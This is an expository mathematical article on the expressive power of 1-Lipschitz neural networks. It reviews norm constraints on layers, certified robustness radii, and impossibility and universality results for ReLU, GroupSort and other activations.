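# Can 1-Lipschitz neural networks approximate every 1-Lipschitz function?

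## Lipschitz constraints and the question they raise

A function is Lipschitz if there is a limit on how fast its output can change. This means that some number L satisfies ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y. The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant. For f(x) = 3x, the constant is 3. For example, the inputs 2 and 2.1 are 0.1 apart, and their outputs, 6 and 6.3, are 0.3 apart. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its constant is at most 1, so its outputs are never further apart than its inputs. The condition is named after the mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who first wrote down a version of it in 1864 in a study of Fourier series, according to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026).

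Neural networks are functions too, made of simple layers applied in sequence. Ordinary training fits the numbers in those layers to data without limiting how steep the function becomes, so a change too faint to see in a photograph can flip an image classifier's answer. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. A network with a small, known Lipschitz constant comes with a guarantee against them. People also train 1-Lipschitz networks to estimate the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions, which is a maximum over all 1-Lipschitz functions. Lipschitz constants also matter in flow matching, which generates samples by following a learned velocity field. *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer, 2026) points out that the standard error bound for flow matching grows exponentially with the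 field's Lipschitz constant.

The usual way to build a 1-Lipschitz network is to restrict every layer, which might rule out useful functions. Brau and colleagues ask whether such an architecture can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. The answer depends on how one measures distance, which nonlinearity the network uses, and what kind of approximation is required.

### Distances and matrices

The Euclidean norm measures a vector's length as the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, and the maximum norm measures it as the largest absolute value among the coordinates. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 in the Euclidean norm and 4 in the maximum norm.

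A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a fixed vector, and applies a nonlinearity. The added vector shifts all points equally, so it doesn't change the distances between them. The matrix can stretch these distances, and its operator norm is the largest factor by which it does so. For Euclidean length, this is the largest singular value of the matrix, called the spectral norm. For the maximum norm, it is the largest sum of absolute values in any row.

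The matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) satisfies a spectral-norm constraint but breaks the ∞-norm constraint, which allows absolute row sums of at most 1. Its columns are perpendicular and have length 1, so it preserves Euclidean length and its spectral norm is 1. But the absolute values in each row sum to 1.4, and it sends (1, 1) to (1.4, 0.2), which increases the maximum norm by a factor of 1.4. The matrix with both rows equal to (1, 0) satisfies the ∞-norm constraint but breaks the spectral-norm constraint. Its row sums are 1, but it sends (1, 0) to (1, 1), which has Euclidean length √2. Neither constraint implies the other, so a theorem about one needs a separate proof for the other.

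The nonlinearity, or activation, can be elementwise, meaning that it treats each coordinate separately. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is elementwise and sends each coordinate t to max(t, 0). *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) applied GroupSort to this problem. GroupSort splits the coordinates into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, which sends a pair (u, v) to (max(u, v), min(u, v)). All of these activations are 1-Lipschitz in both norms, but they affect gradients differently. When gradients pass back through the layers during training, ReLU multiplies the gradient by zero at each coordinate that was negative. Sorting only reorders coordinates, so the gradient keeps its length. Anil and colleagues call this gradient norm preservation. It matters because constrained layers cannot amplify a slope to make up for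 what another layer has lost.

### Why people constrain layers

Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L₁ and g has constant L₂. Then

‖f(g(x)) − f(g(y))‖ ≤ L₁‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L₁L₂‖x − y‖.

The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. The activations above have constant 1, so a network's constant is at most the product of the operator norms of its matrices. If every matrix has norm at most 1, in the same norm throughout, the network is 1-Lipschitz. This requirement on each layer is called the layer-wise constraint.

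Computing a network's Lipschitz constant after training it without constraints is hard. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proves that even for a two-layer ReLU network, deciding whether the Euclidean constant is below a given number is NP-hard. An algorithm that always did this in polynomial time would yield polynomial-time algorithms for a large family of problems widely believed to have none. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) extended the result to every p-norm, a family that includes both norms above. With three or more layers, even approximating the constant within a fixed factor is NP-hard. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions, so one can in principle find the constant by listing the regions and taking the steepest. With ℓ layers, n neurons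 per layer and d inputs, the time this takes grows roughly like n to the power (ℓ − 1)d, and d runs into the thousands for an image. Froese and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no algorithm does essentially better.

The product of the norms is easy to compute, but for a network trained without constraints it can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*. On the interval from 0 to 1, let Z(x) = ½ − |x − ½|, a tent with slopes 1 and −1. Two ReLU neurons compute it, using two matrices of spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2 while the true constant is 1. Applying Z again to its own output changes nothing, because Z(x) = x for x between 0 and ½. But each added copy of Z doubles the bound, so it is 2 to the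 power m after m copies, or 1,024 after ten. The bound is loose because it doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons in each layer are never active at once.

The gap also appears in less contrived networks. Scaman and Virmaux considered an idealized case in which each matrix has one dominant direction and the directions of neighbouring matrices are unrelated. Each activation layer then makes the bound looser by a factor of about π, so the total factor for five linear layers is about 100. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, trained a small network without any constraint and found that their computed bound was about 40 times the steepest slope found by a random search. Part of that factor may be due to the search missing the steepest point.

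If every layer is constrained to be 1-Lipschitz from the start, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz too, so there is no need to compute a bound. Training then searches only among networks that satisfy this constraint.

### From a score gap to a certified radius

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Write F for the function that produces the vector of scores, and suppose F is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm. At an input x, let class y lead, and let j be any rival. Someone adds a perturbation δ to the input. The scores change by a vector a = F(x + δ) − F(x), whose length is at most ‖δ‖. The lead of y over j changes by a_y − a_j, and

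|a_y − a_j| ≤ |a_y| + |a_j| ≤ √2 · √(a_y² + a_j²) ≤ √2 · ‖δ‖.

So the rival cannot overtake as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than the lead divided by √2. The lead over the closest rival is the smallest, so the gap between the top two scores divided by √2 is a certified radius, meaning that no smaller change to the input can change the predicted class. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the result in this form. The √2 comes from the worst case, in which the perturbation lowers the top score and raises the rival's by equal amounts. If the top scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the radius is 0.5/√2, about 0.35.

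For a score function with Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2 L, so a bound on L that is 40 times too large makes the radius 40 times too small. In the maximum norm, each of the two scores can change by L times the full size of the perturbation, so 2 replaces √2 in the divisor. A theorem in the tutorial by Brau and colleagues covers both cases. Once L is known, computing the certificate takes one evaluation of the network.

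A large gap between the top two class scores doesn't guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is also known. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary deep network, ResNet-56, with a 1-Lipschitz one around a single photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a gap of only about 0.34.

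A certificate shows only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. Researchers therefore report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

### Three questions about expressive power

No 1-Lipschitz network can approximate x² on a large interval. Between 0 and 10, x² rises by 100, while a 1-Lipschitz function can rise by at most 10, so the network must be off by at least 45 at one of the endpoints. This follows from the definition and holds for any architecture. Limits of 1-Lipschitz functions are also 1-Lipschitz, so constrained networks can at best approximate all 1-Lipschitz functions, which makes that set the fair target. Steeper functions can still be approximated by rescaling if their steepness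 is known. For example, x²/20 is 1-Lipschitz on the interval from 0 to 10, so a network can approximate it and have its output multiplied by 20 to approximate x², though this also multiplies the error by 20.

A class of networks is universal, or dense, in this target set if it can approximate every function in the set to within any positive error, uniformly on a compact (closed and bounded) domain. "Uniformly" means that the same error bound holds at every point of the domain.

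The literature contains three questions that are easy to run together:

- Exact representation: is there a network that equals the target everywhere on the domain?
- Approximation by networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole, with no condition on the separate layers.
- Approximation by networks in which every layer is 1-Lipschitz.

The absolute value function shows that a network can be 1-Lipschitz even if its layers are not. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a ReLU network with two neurons computes it exactly, and the network is 1-Lipschitz because |x| is. But its two weight matrices, the column (1, −1) and the row (1, 1), each have spectral norm √2. Dividing both by √2 satisfies the layer-wise constraint but turns the function into |x|/2, and the constraint prevents any later layer from doubling it. A MaxMin network can compute |x| using only matrices of spectral norm 1. It sorts the pair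 (x/√2, −x/√2), then divides the difference of the sorted values by √2. ReLU networks under the same constraint can approximate |x| arbitrarily closely but cannot equal it. Under the ∞-norm constraint, they cannot approximate it arbitrarily closely either.

A proof that a function cannot be represented exactly therefore does not show whether it can be approximated. Papers have often discussed the two without distinguishing them. Anil and colleagues wrote in their introduction that norm-constrained ReLU networks cannot approximate the absolute value, which is correct for the ∞-norm constraint but now known to be wrong for the spectral norm. As late as November 2026, Shi and colleagues cited the absolute value as a simple function on which spectral-norm constraints restrict ReLU networks, which is still true for exact representation.

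### Networks constrained only as a whole

It has been known for years that networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, at least when the output is a single number. One proof uses interpolation. Given sample points x₁, …, x_N with values y₁, …, y_N, where no two values are further apart than their points, the problem is whether some piecewise linear function passes through all of them and is still 1-Lipschitz.

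The obvious method, piecewise linear interpolation, can violate the 1-Lipschitz condition. It divides the domain into triangles with corners at the samples and fits a flat piece over each. In the plane, for example, the samples might have the value 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every pair of samples satisfies the condition, but the flat piece through all three is f(s, t) = s + t. Its slope in the diagonal direction is √2, which exceeds the limit of 1.

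Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues (2022), in *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks*, gave a formula that works in every p-norm. In the Euclidean case it starts from an affine function for each pair of samples,

gᵢⱼ(x) = yᵢ + (yⱼ − yᵢ) · ⟨xⱼ − xᵢ, x − xᵢ⟩ / ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖²,

where the angle brackets denote the dot product and gᵢᵢ is the constant yᵢ. This function takes the right value at both samples, changes only along the line between them, and has slope |yⱼ − yᵢ| / ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖, which is at most 1. Then

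g(x) = minᵢ maxⱼ gᵢⱼ(x).

The function g passes through every sample. Each inner maximum gᵢ equals yᵢ at xᵢ, because all its pieces do. At any other sample xⱼ it is at least yⱼ, because its piece gᵢⱼ equals yⱼ there. So at xⱼ every function in the outer minimum is at least yⱼ, and gⱼ equals yⱼ. The function g is also 1-Lipschitz, because maxima and minima of 1-Lipschitz functions are 1-Lipschitz. On the triangle above, the formula gives max(s, t), whose slope is 1. Its value at the midpoint of the long side is ½, while the flat piece had the value 1 there.

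We can choose samples of the target f so densely that every point of the domain lies within η of one. The functions f and g agree at the samples, and each changes by at most η between any point and its nearest sample, so they differ by at most 2η everywhere. ReLU networks can compute g exactly, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and a ReLU layer can pass b forward as ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). Hence ReLU networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole are dense in the scalar 1-Lipschitz functions, for every p-norm.

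Eckstein (2020), in *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions*, had already reached the same conclusion with a single hidden layer, for any norm on the inputs, and for smooth non-polynomial activations as well as ReLU. The proof first shrinks the target by a factor slightly below 1 and smooths it, so that its slopes stay a little under the limit. Older theorems show that a network can match both the values and the first derivatives of this smoothed function as closely as needed. If the error in the derivatives is small enough, the network's slopes also stay within the limit, so the network is 1-Lipschitz. A compactness argument also shows that one width is enough for all targets at a given accuracy, because finitely many 1-Lipschitz functions, up to a constant shift, come close to all the others.

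Neither proof bounds the norms of the individual layers. In Eckstein's networks the weights can be arbitrarily large, as long as the terms of the sum cancel well enough to keep the total slope below 1. In the max-min formula, the comparisons require layers with norms above 1. Computing max(a, b) as above takes one matrix of spectral norm about 1.85 and another of about 1.73. Their product is about 3.2, although the function's true Lipschitz constant is 1. A knockout tournament among 1,024 affine functions has ten rounds, so the product of the norms from the comparisons alone is more than 100,000. Scaling the layers down to norm 1 would reduce the function's slope by the same factor.

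So someone who wants a certificate may have a 1-Lipschitz network but, in general, no feasible way to check that it is 1-Lipschitz. Eckstein calls the class an idealized version of what people do in practice, and Neumayer and colleagues say their own corollary has "limited practical relevance" because of the NP-hardness. In 2022, they described it as an open problem which functions networks with 1-Lipschitz layers can approximate. For ReLU and the Euclidean norm, the problem stayed open until November 2026, when Goujon (2026) proved in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* that these networks are also dense, for any number of outputs. The proof was checked in the proof assistant Lean. Since a network with 1-Lipschitz layers is also 1-Lipschitz as a whole, the theorem extends the older density result to vector-valued functions, which the max-min formula does not cover because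 vectors, unlike numbers, have no standard order.

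## Proofs of what constrained networks cannot do

Before November 2026, most theoretical results on ReLU networks under the layer-wise constraint were about what the networks cannot do. Proofs for the spectral norm showed that the networks cannot represent certain functions exactly, but did not settle whether approximation is possible. Proofs for the ∞-norm ruled out approximation as well, and one of them applies to every elementwise activation.

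Much of this work starts from the intuition that constrained ReLU networks trade slope for nonlinearity, as Goujon describes it. A ReLU network can be nonlinear only if some inputs fall in the flat part of the activation, and constrained layers cannot restore the slope lost there.

### Full slope everywhere leaves only linear functions

Anil and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. It applies to single-output networks whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activation is elementwise, 1-Lipschitz and monotonic (never decreasing), such as ReLU, the sigmoid or tanh. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 at almost every input, the network is linear, up to an added constant.

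The proof works backwards from the output. Let z₁, …, zₘ be the numbers that enter the last activation φ. The last weight matrix is a single row w = (w₁, …, wₘ), because there is only one output. The network computes

f(x) = w₁φ(z₁) + … + wₘφ(zₘ) + b.

By the chain rule, its gradient is wDJ. Here D is the diagonal matrix of the slopes dᵢ = φ′(zᵢ), and J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the zᵢ with respect to the inputs. The earlier layers are all 1-Lipschitz, so J has spectral norm at most 1. The slopes dᵢ lie between 0 and 1. Therefore

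1 = ‖wDJ‖ ≤ ‖wD‖ ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ 1.

The chain starts and ends at 1, so everything in it equals 1. In particular, wD and w have the same length, which means that

‖w‖² − ‖wD‖² = (1 − d₁²)w₁² + … + (1 − dₘ²)wₘ² = 0.

No term in this sum is negative, so each one is zero. If wᵢ = 0, unit i has no influence on the output. Otherwise its slope dᵢ is 1 at almost every input, so the activation only adds a constant to zᵢ. For a ReLU unit, this means zᵢ is never negative. The last activation layer therefore adds no nonlinearity, and one can multiply the matrices on either side of it into a single matrix, whose spectral norm is still at most 1. The shortened network computes the same function, so the same argument removes its last activation layer, and so on until only one matrix is left.

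The absolute value has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, but it isn't linear, so no such network can represent it exactly. These networks also can't represent the distance from a fixed point a, whose gradient has length 1 everywhere except at a. Functions like these come up in estimating a Wasserstein distance, because the best function in that problem has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere.

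The proof uses monotonicity only once, to conclude from dᵢ² = 1 that dᵢ = 1. If φ is the absolute value, dᵢ can be 1 at some inputs and −1 at others. The sum above is still zero, but the layer is nonlinear because it folds its input space. Sorting can also make a function nonlinear without reducing its slope, which is why Anil and colleagues made gradient norm preservation their design rule.

Anil and colleagues proved that if a constrained network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, one can replace each weight matrix with one whose singular values all equal 1, without changing the function. Requiring all singular values to be 1 therefore doesn't limit which of these functions the network can represent. A spectral-norm constraint limits only the largest singular value, so a matrix can satisfy it and still shrink vectors in most directions.

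A classifier's scores don't need slope 1 everywhere, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to classifiers. To look for the same effect in them, Anil and colleagues trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On the training data, the ReLU network's steepest slopes were nearer to 8, while the GroupSort network's came closer to 10. Smaller Lipschitz constants also made ReLU units positive more often. At worst, about 10% of the units were positive for all the training data and so added no nonlinearity. Anil and colleagues said it was unclear how much this reduces expressive power.

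### How far one hidden layer gets

With a single hidden layer, ReLU networks under the spectral-norm constraint cannot even come close to the absolute value. Such a network has the form

f(x) = u₁ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + … + uₙReLU(wₙx + bₙ) + c,

where the vectors u and w both have length at most 1. Each unit has one kink, where the slope of f changes by |uᵢwᵢ|. The total change of slope is therefore at most

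|u₁w₁| + … + |uₙwₙ| ≤ ‖u‖ · ‖w‖ ≤ 1.

The slope of a|x| changes by 2a at zero, so the network can represent this function exactly only if a is at most ½. Two units are enough to represent |x|/2.

Adding a constant helps only a little. The quantity f(1) + f(−1) − 2f(0) measures how far f bends upwards between −1 and 1. Each unit contributes at most |uᵢwᵢ| to it, so it is at most 1 for the network, while for |x| it is 2. The two values therefore differ by at least 1. If the network is within e of |x| at −1, 0 and 1, they differ by at most 4e, so e is at least ¼. The function |x|/2 + ¼ has an error of exactly ¼ on this interval, so it is the best that one hidden layer can do, however many units it has.

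Neumayer and colleagues proved the general version for every p-norm. When a network with one hidden layer and p-norm constraints computes a function of one variable, the function's total change of slope cannot exceed that of the activation, which is 1 for ReLU.

### At most one piece of full slope

The theorem of Anil and colleagues covers deep networks, but only for targets whose gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere. It therefore doesn't cover the hat function, which rises from 0 to 1 with slope 1, falls back to 0 with slope −1, and is flat everywhere else.

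Neumayer and colleagues extended the result to piecewise linear activations that, like ReLU, have slope 1 on one interval and slopes with absolute value below 1 elsewhere. Under p-norm constraints with any p above 1, a single-output network with such an activation has slope 1 on at most one linear piece.

Their proof is by induction on the number of layers. A network with no activation has only one piece, so the claim holds. For a longer network, split off the first layer. By assumption, the remaining network has at most one piece of full slope, on which its gradient is some vector v. An input gets full slope from the whole network only if two conditions hold:

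- The first layer sends the input into that one piece.
- Every first-layer unit i with vᵢ ≠ 0 is on the part of its activation that has slope 1.

If a unit breaks the second condition, it shortens v by multiplying vᵢ by a factor with absolute value below 1, and the layer before it cannot restore the lost length. The network computes the same linear function plus a constant for all inputs that meet both conditions, so these inputs belong to a single piece.

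These networks cannot represent the absolute value or the hat function, because each has two pieces of full slope. Soft thresholding, a standard operation in signal processing, moves every number towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. The networks cannot represent it either, because its slopes are 1, 0 and 1.

The result is false for p = 1. In that case, the constraint requires the absolute values in each column of a weight matrix to sum to at most 1. The identity matrix and the row (1, 1) both satisfy this, and a network with these as its two layers computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). In the 1-norm, this function has the maximum allowed slope, 1, wherever at least one input is positive, and it has three linear pieces there.

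Both theorems are about slopes of exactly 1, so they rule out representing the target exactly but not approximating it. For example, neither rules out 0.999|x|, which is within 0.001 of |x| between −1 and 1.

Activations that preserve the gradient norm also have limits of this sort. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, studied a zigzag with two kinks:

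- N(x) = x + 1 for x below −½,
- N(x) = −x between −½ and ½,
- N(x) = x − 1 for x above ½.

They proved that under the spectral-norm constraint, no activation made of two linear pieces can represent this function on the whole line. MaxMin cannot either, because it can be written with absolute values and rotations. Beyond the kinks, the zigzag rises by 2x − 2 between −x and x, so its average slope approaches 1 as x grows. A network that represents it must therefore keep these two points almost 2x apart. But taking the absolute value of a coordinate that runs from −∞ to ∞ brings its two ends together, and the distance lost grows with x. The network therefore cannot use the absolute value to fold its input, so it is linear.

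The argument depends on the unbounded domain. To the right of −3/2, the function |1 − |x + ½|| − ½ equals the zigzag exactly, with only two folds. Prach and Lampert also trained MaxMin networks on inputs between −3 and 3, and concluded from the poor fit that even approximation seemed impossible there. Goujon's theorem has since shown that it is possible. A MaxMin unit that receives the pair (x, 0) returns ReLU(x) as its larger value, so MaxMin networks can approximate whatever ReLU networks can. Prach and Lampert's statement that MaxMin is "not universal" is still correct, because by "universal" they mean able to represent piecewise linear functions exactly.

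### A limit on bending under the ∞-norm constraint

Under the ∞-norm constraint, ReLU networks fail at approximation too. The proof comes from Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. They measured how much a function of one variable bends by adding up all the changes in its slope, and then adding the sizes of its slopes at the far left and the far right. They called the sum the intrinsic variability of the slope. Here are some values:

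| Function | Total change of slope | Slopes at the two ends | Intrinsic variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(x) | 1 | 0 and 1 | 2 |
| \|x\| | 2 | −1 and 1 | 4 |
| The zigzag N(x) | 4 | 1 and 1 | 6 |

Huster and colleagues studied how a network's output changes as its input moves along a straight line at speed 1 in the maximum norm. They proved that if all weight matrices satisfy the ∞-norm constraint, the intrinsic variability of this output is at most 2, regardless of the network's depth and width. They did this by tracking the intrinsic variability through the layers.

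At the start, each input coordinate is a linear function of the position on the line, with a slope between -1 and 1. Its intrinsic variability is at most 2.

Each output of a weight matrix is a weighted sum of the units before it. The intrinsic variability of a weighted sum is at most the sum of the units' intrinsic variabilities, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. The absolute values of the weights in each row add up to at most 1, so if no unit's intrinsic variability exceeds 2 before the matrix, none does after it.

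ReLU sets a function to zero wherever it is negative. If the function enters a dip below zero with slope −a and leaves with slope b, its slope must change by at least a + b within the dip. After ReLU, the slope goes from −a to 0 and then from 0 to b, a total change of exactly a + b. If the function stays negative indefinitely on one side, ReLU removes the slope at that end and adds one change of slope to zero, which is no larger than what it removed. So ReLU never increases the intrinsic variability.

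Since a|x| has an intrinsic variability of 4a, these networks can represent it only when a is at most ½. One hidden layer is enough to reach this limit, and more layers do not raise it.

The slopes at the ends also matter for approximation on a bounded interval. Between any two points on the line, the change of slope plus the sizes of the slopes at those two points is at most 2, because any slope at a point must either continue to the end of the line or change along the way. Suppose a network is within e of |x| between −1 and 1. It falls by at least 1 − 2e from −1 to 0 and rises by at least 1 − 2e from 0 to 1, so its slope is −(1 − 2e) or steeper somewhere in the first interval and at least 1 − 2e somewhere in the second. These two slopes differ by at least 2 − 4e, and their sizes add up to at least 2 − 4e. Therefore 4 − 8e is at most 2, and e is at least ¼. Again |x|/2 + ¼ reaches this error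 exactly. The limit of ¼ holds at every depth under the ∞-norm constraint, but only for one hidden layer under the spectral-norm constraint, where deeper networks get below it.

Neumayer and colleagues used a simpler part of the bound, which leaves out the end slopes and limits the total change of slope along any line to 2. If a sequence of functions that satisfy this limit converges uniformly, the limit function satisfies it too, so these networks cannot approximate any function whose total change exceeds 2 along some line. The zigzag N(x) has a total change of 4, so they cannot approximate it. The absolute value has a total change of exactly 2, so ruling it out requires the end slopes from the argument of Huster and colleagues.

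The limit is more severe for functions that oscillate more. The sine function is 1-Lipschitz, and its slope changes by a total of 4 in every period. Over ten periods the total is 40, so the networks can approximate the function only if it is scaled down to a twentieth of its height or less.

Huster and colleagues also found a sign that the limit matters in practice. They compared the product of the norms with a tighter bound, computed from both layers of a small network jointly. On MNIST, the joint bound led to better certificates. Along one line through the input space, the network trained with it had an intrinsic variability of more than twice its Lipschitz bound. No ReLU network whose product of ∞-norms equals that bound could compute the same function. They took this to suggest, but not prove, that the better certificates came from greater expressive power.

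Their paper gives an incorrect argument for extending the limit to spectral-norm constraints. It claims that the spectral norm of a matrix is never larger than its ∞-norm, but the matrix with both rows equal to (1, 0) has spectral norm √2 and ∞-norm 1. Even if the inequality were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because every network with the ∞-norm constraint would also satisfy the spectral-norm constraint, and a limit on the smaller class need not hold for the larger one.

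The proof fails for the spectral norm at the step involving the weight matrix, because a row of weights can have Euclidean length 1 and still have a large sum. For example, a row of 100 weights, each equal to 0.1, has length 1 but adds up to 10, so one such layer could in principle multiply the intrinsic variability by 10. Goujon's theorem shows that deep networks can in fact overcome the limit.

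### No elementwise activation helps with the maximum

In one dimension, the failure under the ∞-norm constraint is due to ReLU. Neumayer and colleagues showed this by applying the functions |x| − 1/2ᵏ one after another, for k = 1, 2, …, m. The result is a sawtooth with 2ᵐ linear pieces, each with slope 1 or −1, and a total change of slope of 2(2ᵐ − 1). For m = 10 that total is 2,046, while a ReLU network under the ∞-norm constraint is limited to 2. The weights can all be 0 or 1, so the construction satisfies every p-norm constraint.

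This raised the hope that a better elementwise activation might make constrained networks universal. Neumayer and colleagues proved that constrained networks whose activations have three linear pieces can approximate anything that constrained networks with other elementwise 1-Lipschitz activations can, but they left open whether this includes every 1-Lipschitz function.

For the ∞-norm constraint the answer is no, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*. Their counterexample is the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1, which is 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm. Whatever elementwise 1-Lipschitz activations a network uses, and however large it is, its error somewhere on this domain is at least

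½ − 1/(2d).

The proof needs only d + 1 inputs: the zero vector and the vectors e₁, …, e_d, where eᵢ has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. For each unit, it considers how much the unit's value changes when the input goes from zero to eᵢ, and adds up these changes over all i.

For a unit in the first layer, the change caused by eᵢ is at most the size of its i-th weight, because the activation is 1-Lipschitz. The sizes of its weights add up to at most 1, so the changes do too. A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of first-layer units. Each of these has changes that add up to at most 1, and the sizes of the new weights again add up to at most 1, so the new unit's changes also add up to at most 1. The same holds for every later layer and for the output f:

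|f(e₁) − f(0)| + … + |f(e_d) − f(0)| ≤ 1.

At least one of these d changes, say the one from zero to eᵢ, is therefore no larger than 1/d. But the maximum goes from 0 to 1 in every case, so the network's errors at zero and at eᵢ add up to at least 1 − 1/d, and one of them is at least half of that.

With two inputs the error is at least ¼, and with 100 inputs it is at least 0.495. The constant function ½ has an error of ½, so with many inputs the best possible network is hardly better than a constant.

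The bound is exact, because a linear function reaches it. The mean of d numbers between 0 and 1 is below their maximum by an amount between 0 and 1 − 1/d, so adding half of 1 − 1/d to the mean gives an error of at most ½ − 1/(2d) everywhere. Activations therefore cannot reduce the worst-case error for this target. Zhang and colleagues proved the same bound for the second-largest number, the median, and every other position in the sorted order.

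The theorem concerns the largest error, which could occur at a single point, but Zhang and colleagues showed that there is always a cube with sides of at least 1/10 throughout which the error is at least 1/20. In high dimensions, such a cube can be a tiny share of the domain. The maximum of 100 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is nearly always close to 0.99, and the constant 0.99 approximates it with an average error below 0.01. So the result doesn't rule out a small average error on such inputs. It does matter for inputs near the corners of the domain, where the coordinates are close to 0 or 1.

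Zhang and colleagues concluded that gradient norm preservation cannot fully explain why these networks fail. The absolute value preserves the size of every gradient coordinate, and it is an elementwise activation, so the theorem covers it. They put the blame on the constrained weight matrices instead. A comparison with the spectral norm supports this. For two numbers s and t between 0 and 1,

max(s, t) = (s + t)/2 + |s − t|/2.

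A network can compute max(|s|, |t|) exactly by taking the absolute values of (s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2, dividing each by √2, and adding the results. Both of its weight matrices have spectral norm 1, so the spectral-norm constraint allows this network. The ∞-norm constraint forbids it because the absolute weights in each row sum to √2, which exceeds 1. The two constraints differ here only in the weights they permit, since the activation is the same.

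Zhang and colleagues described their theorem as a negative answer to Neumayer and colleagues' open problem. That is correct for the ∞-norm constraint, but for the spectral norm, Goujon's theorem gives the opposite answer and needs only ReLU. The bound doesn't apply to GroupSort because GroupSort isn't elementwise, so each of its outputs can depend on several coordinates.

### Certificates for logical OR

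The same reasoning limits the certificates these networks can give. Suppose every input is a list of d zeros and ones, and the label is the logical OR of the coordinates, which is 1 if the list contains at least one 1.

Any two different lists are exactly 1 apart in the maximum norm. The point halfway between them is ½ from each, so no classifier can have a certified radius above ½ at both lists if their labels differ. A nearest-neighbour classifier reaches ½. Its score for each class is minus the distance to the closest example of that class, and these scores are 1-Lipschitz. At every example, the correct class scores 0 and the other scores −1. The certified radius in the maximum norm is half this gap, or ½.

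Zhang and colleagues proved that networks with the ∞-norm constraint and elementwise activations cannot achieve a certified radius above 1/(2d) on every example. Such a network has two outputs, one for each class. As before, each output's changes from zero to the d points eᵢ add up to at most 1, so the changes of both outputs add up to at most 2. For at least one i, the two outputs therefore change by at most 2/d in total. Class 0 must lead at zero and class 1 at eᵢ, so the two leads add up to at most 2/d. The smaller lead is at most 1/d, and the certified radius at that point is at most half the lead, or 1/(2d).

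The limit is ¼ for d = 2 and 0.005 for d = 100, while the largest possible certified radius is ½ in both cases. If the coordinates were pixel brightnesses with 256 levels, a certified radius of 0.005 would cover a change of about one level. A linear function again does as well as any of these networks. It gives class 1 the score m − 1/(2d), where m is the mean of the coordinates, and class 0 the negative of that score, which yields a certified radius of exactly 1/(2d).

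The limit also holds for every other rule that depends only on the number of ones and doesn't always give the same label, such as logical AND, majority vote and parity (whether the number of ones is odd). For OR, the d + 1 examples in the proof are enough to produce the full effect, so the limit doesn't depend on an enormous dataset.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that this helps explain why such networks do poorly on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. The connection is loose, because changing a single coordinate changes the label in the proof, while images of different digits usually differ in many pixels. Mean brightness, a linear function that satisfies the ∞-norm constraint, would distinguish an entirely black image from an entirely white one with a certified radius of ½ for any number of pixels.

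## Universality proofs that use maxima and minima

The limits in the last section apply to networks whose activations treat each coordinate separately. Sorting activations compare coordinates with one another, and Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that networks using them are universal under the ∞-norm constraint. To their knowledge, this was the first universality theorem for norm-constrained networks. Their proof requires only that a class of networks contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members, and that it be able to fit any two data points that a 1-Lipschitz function can fit. Later papers tried to extend the argument to the Euclidean norm, with partial success.

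### The Restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem

A family of real-valued 1-Lipschitz functions on a compact domain is a lattice if, for any two members f and g, it also contains their pointwise maximum max(f, g) and minimum min(f, g). The family separates points if, for any two distinct points x and y and any numbers a and b with |a − b| ≤ ‖x − y‖, some member equals a at x and b at y. By the Restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a family with both properties is dense in the set of all real-valued 1-Lipschitz functions on the domain.

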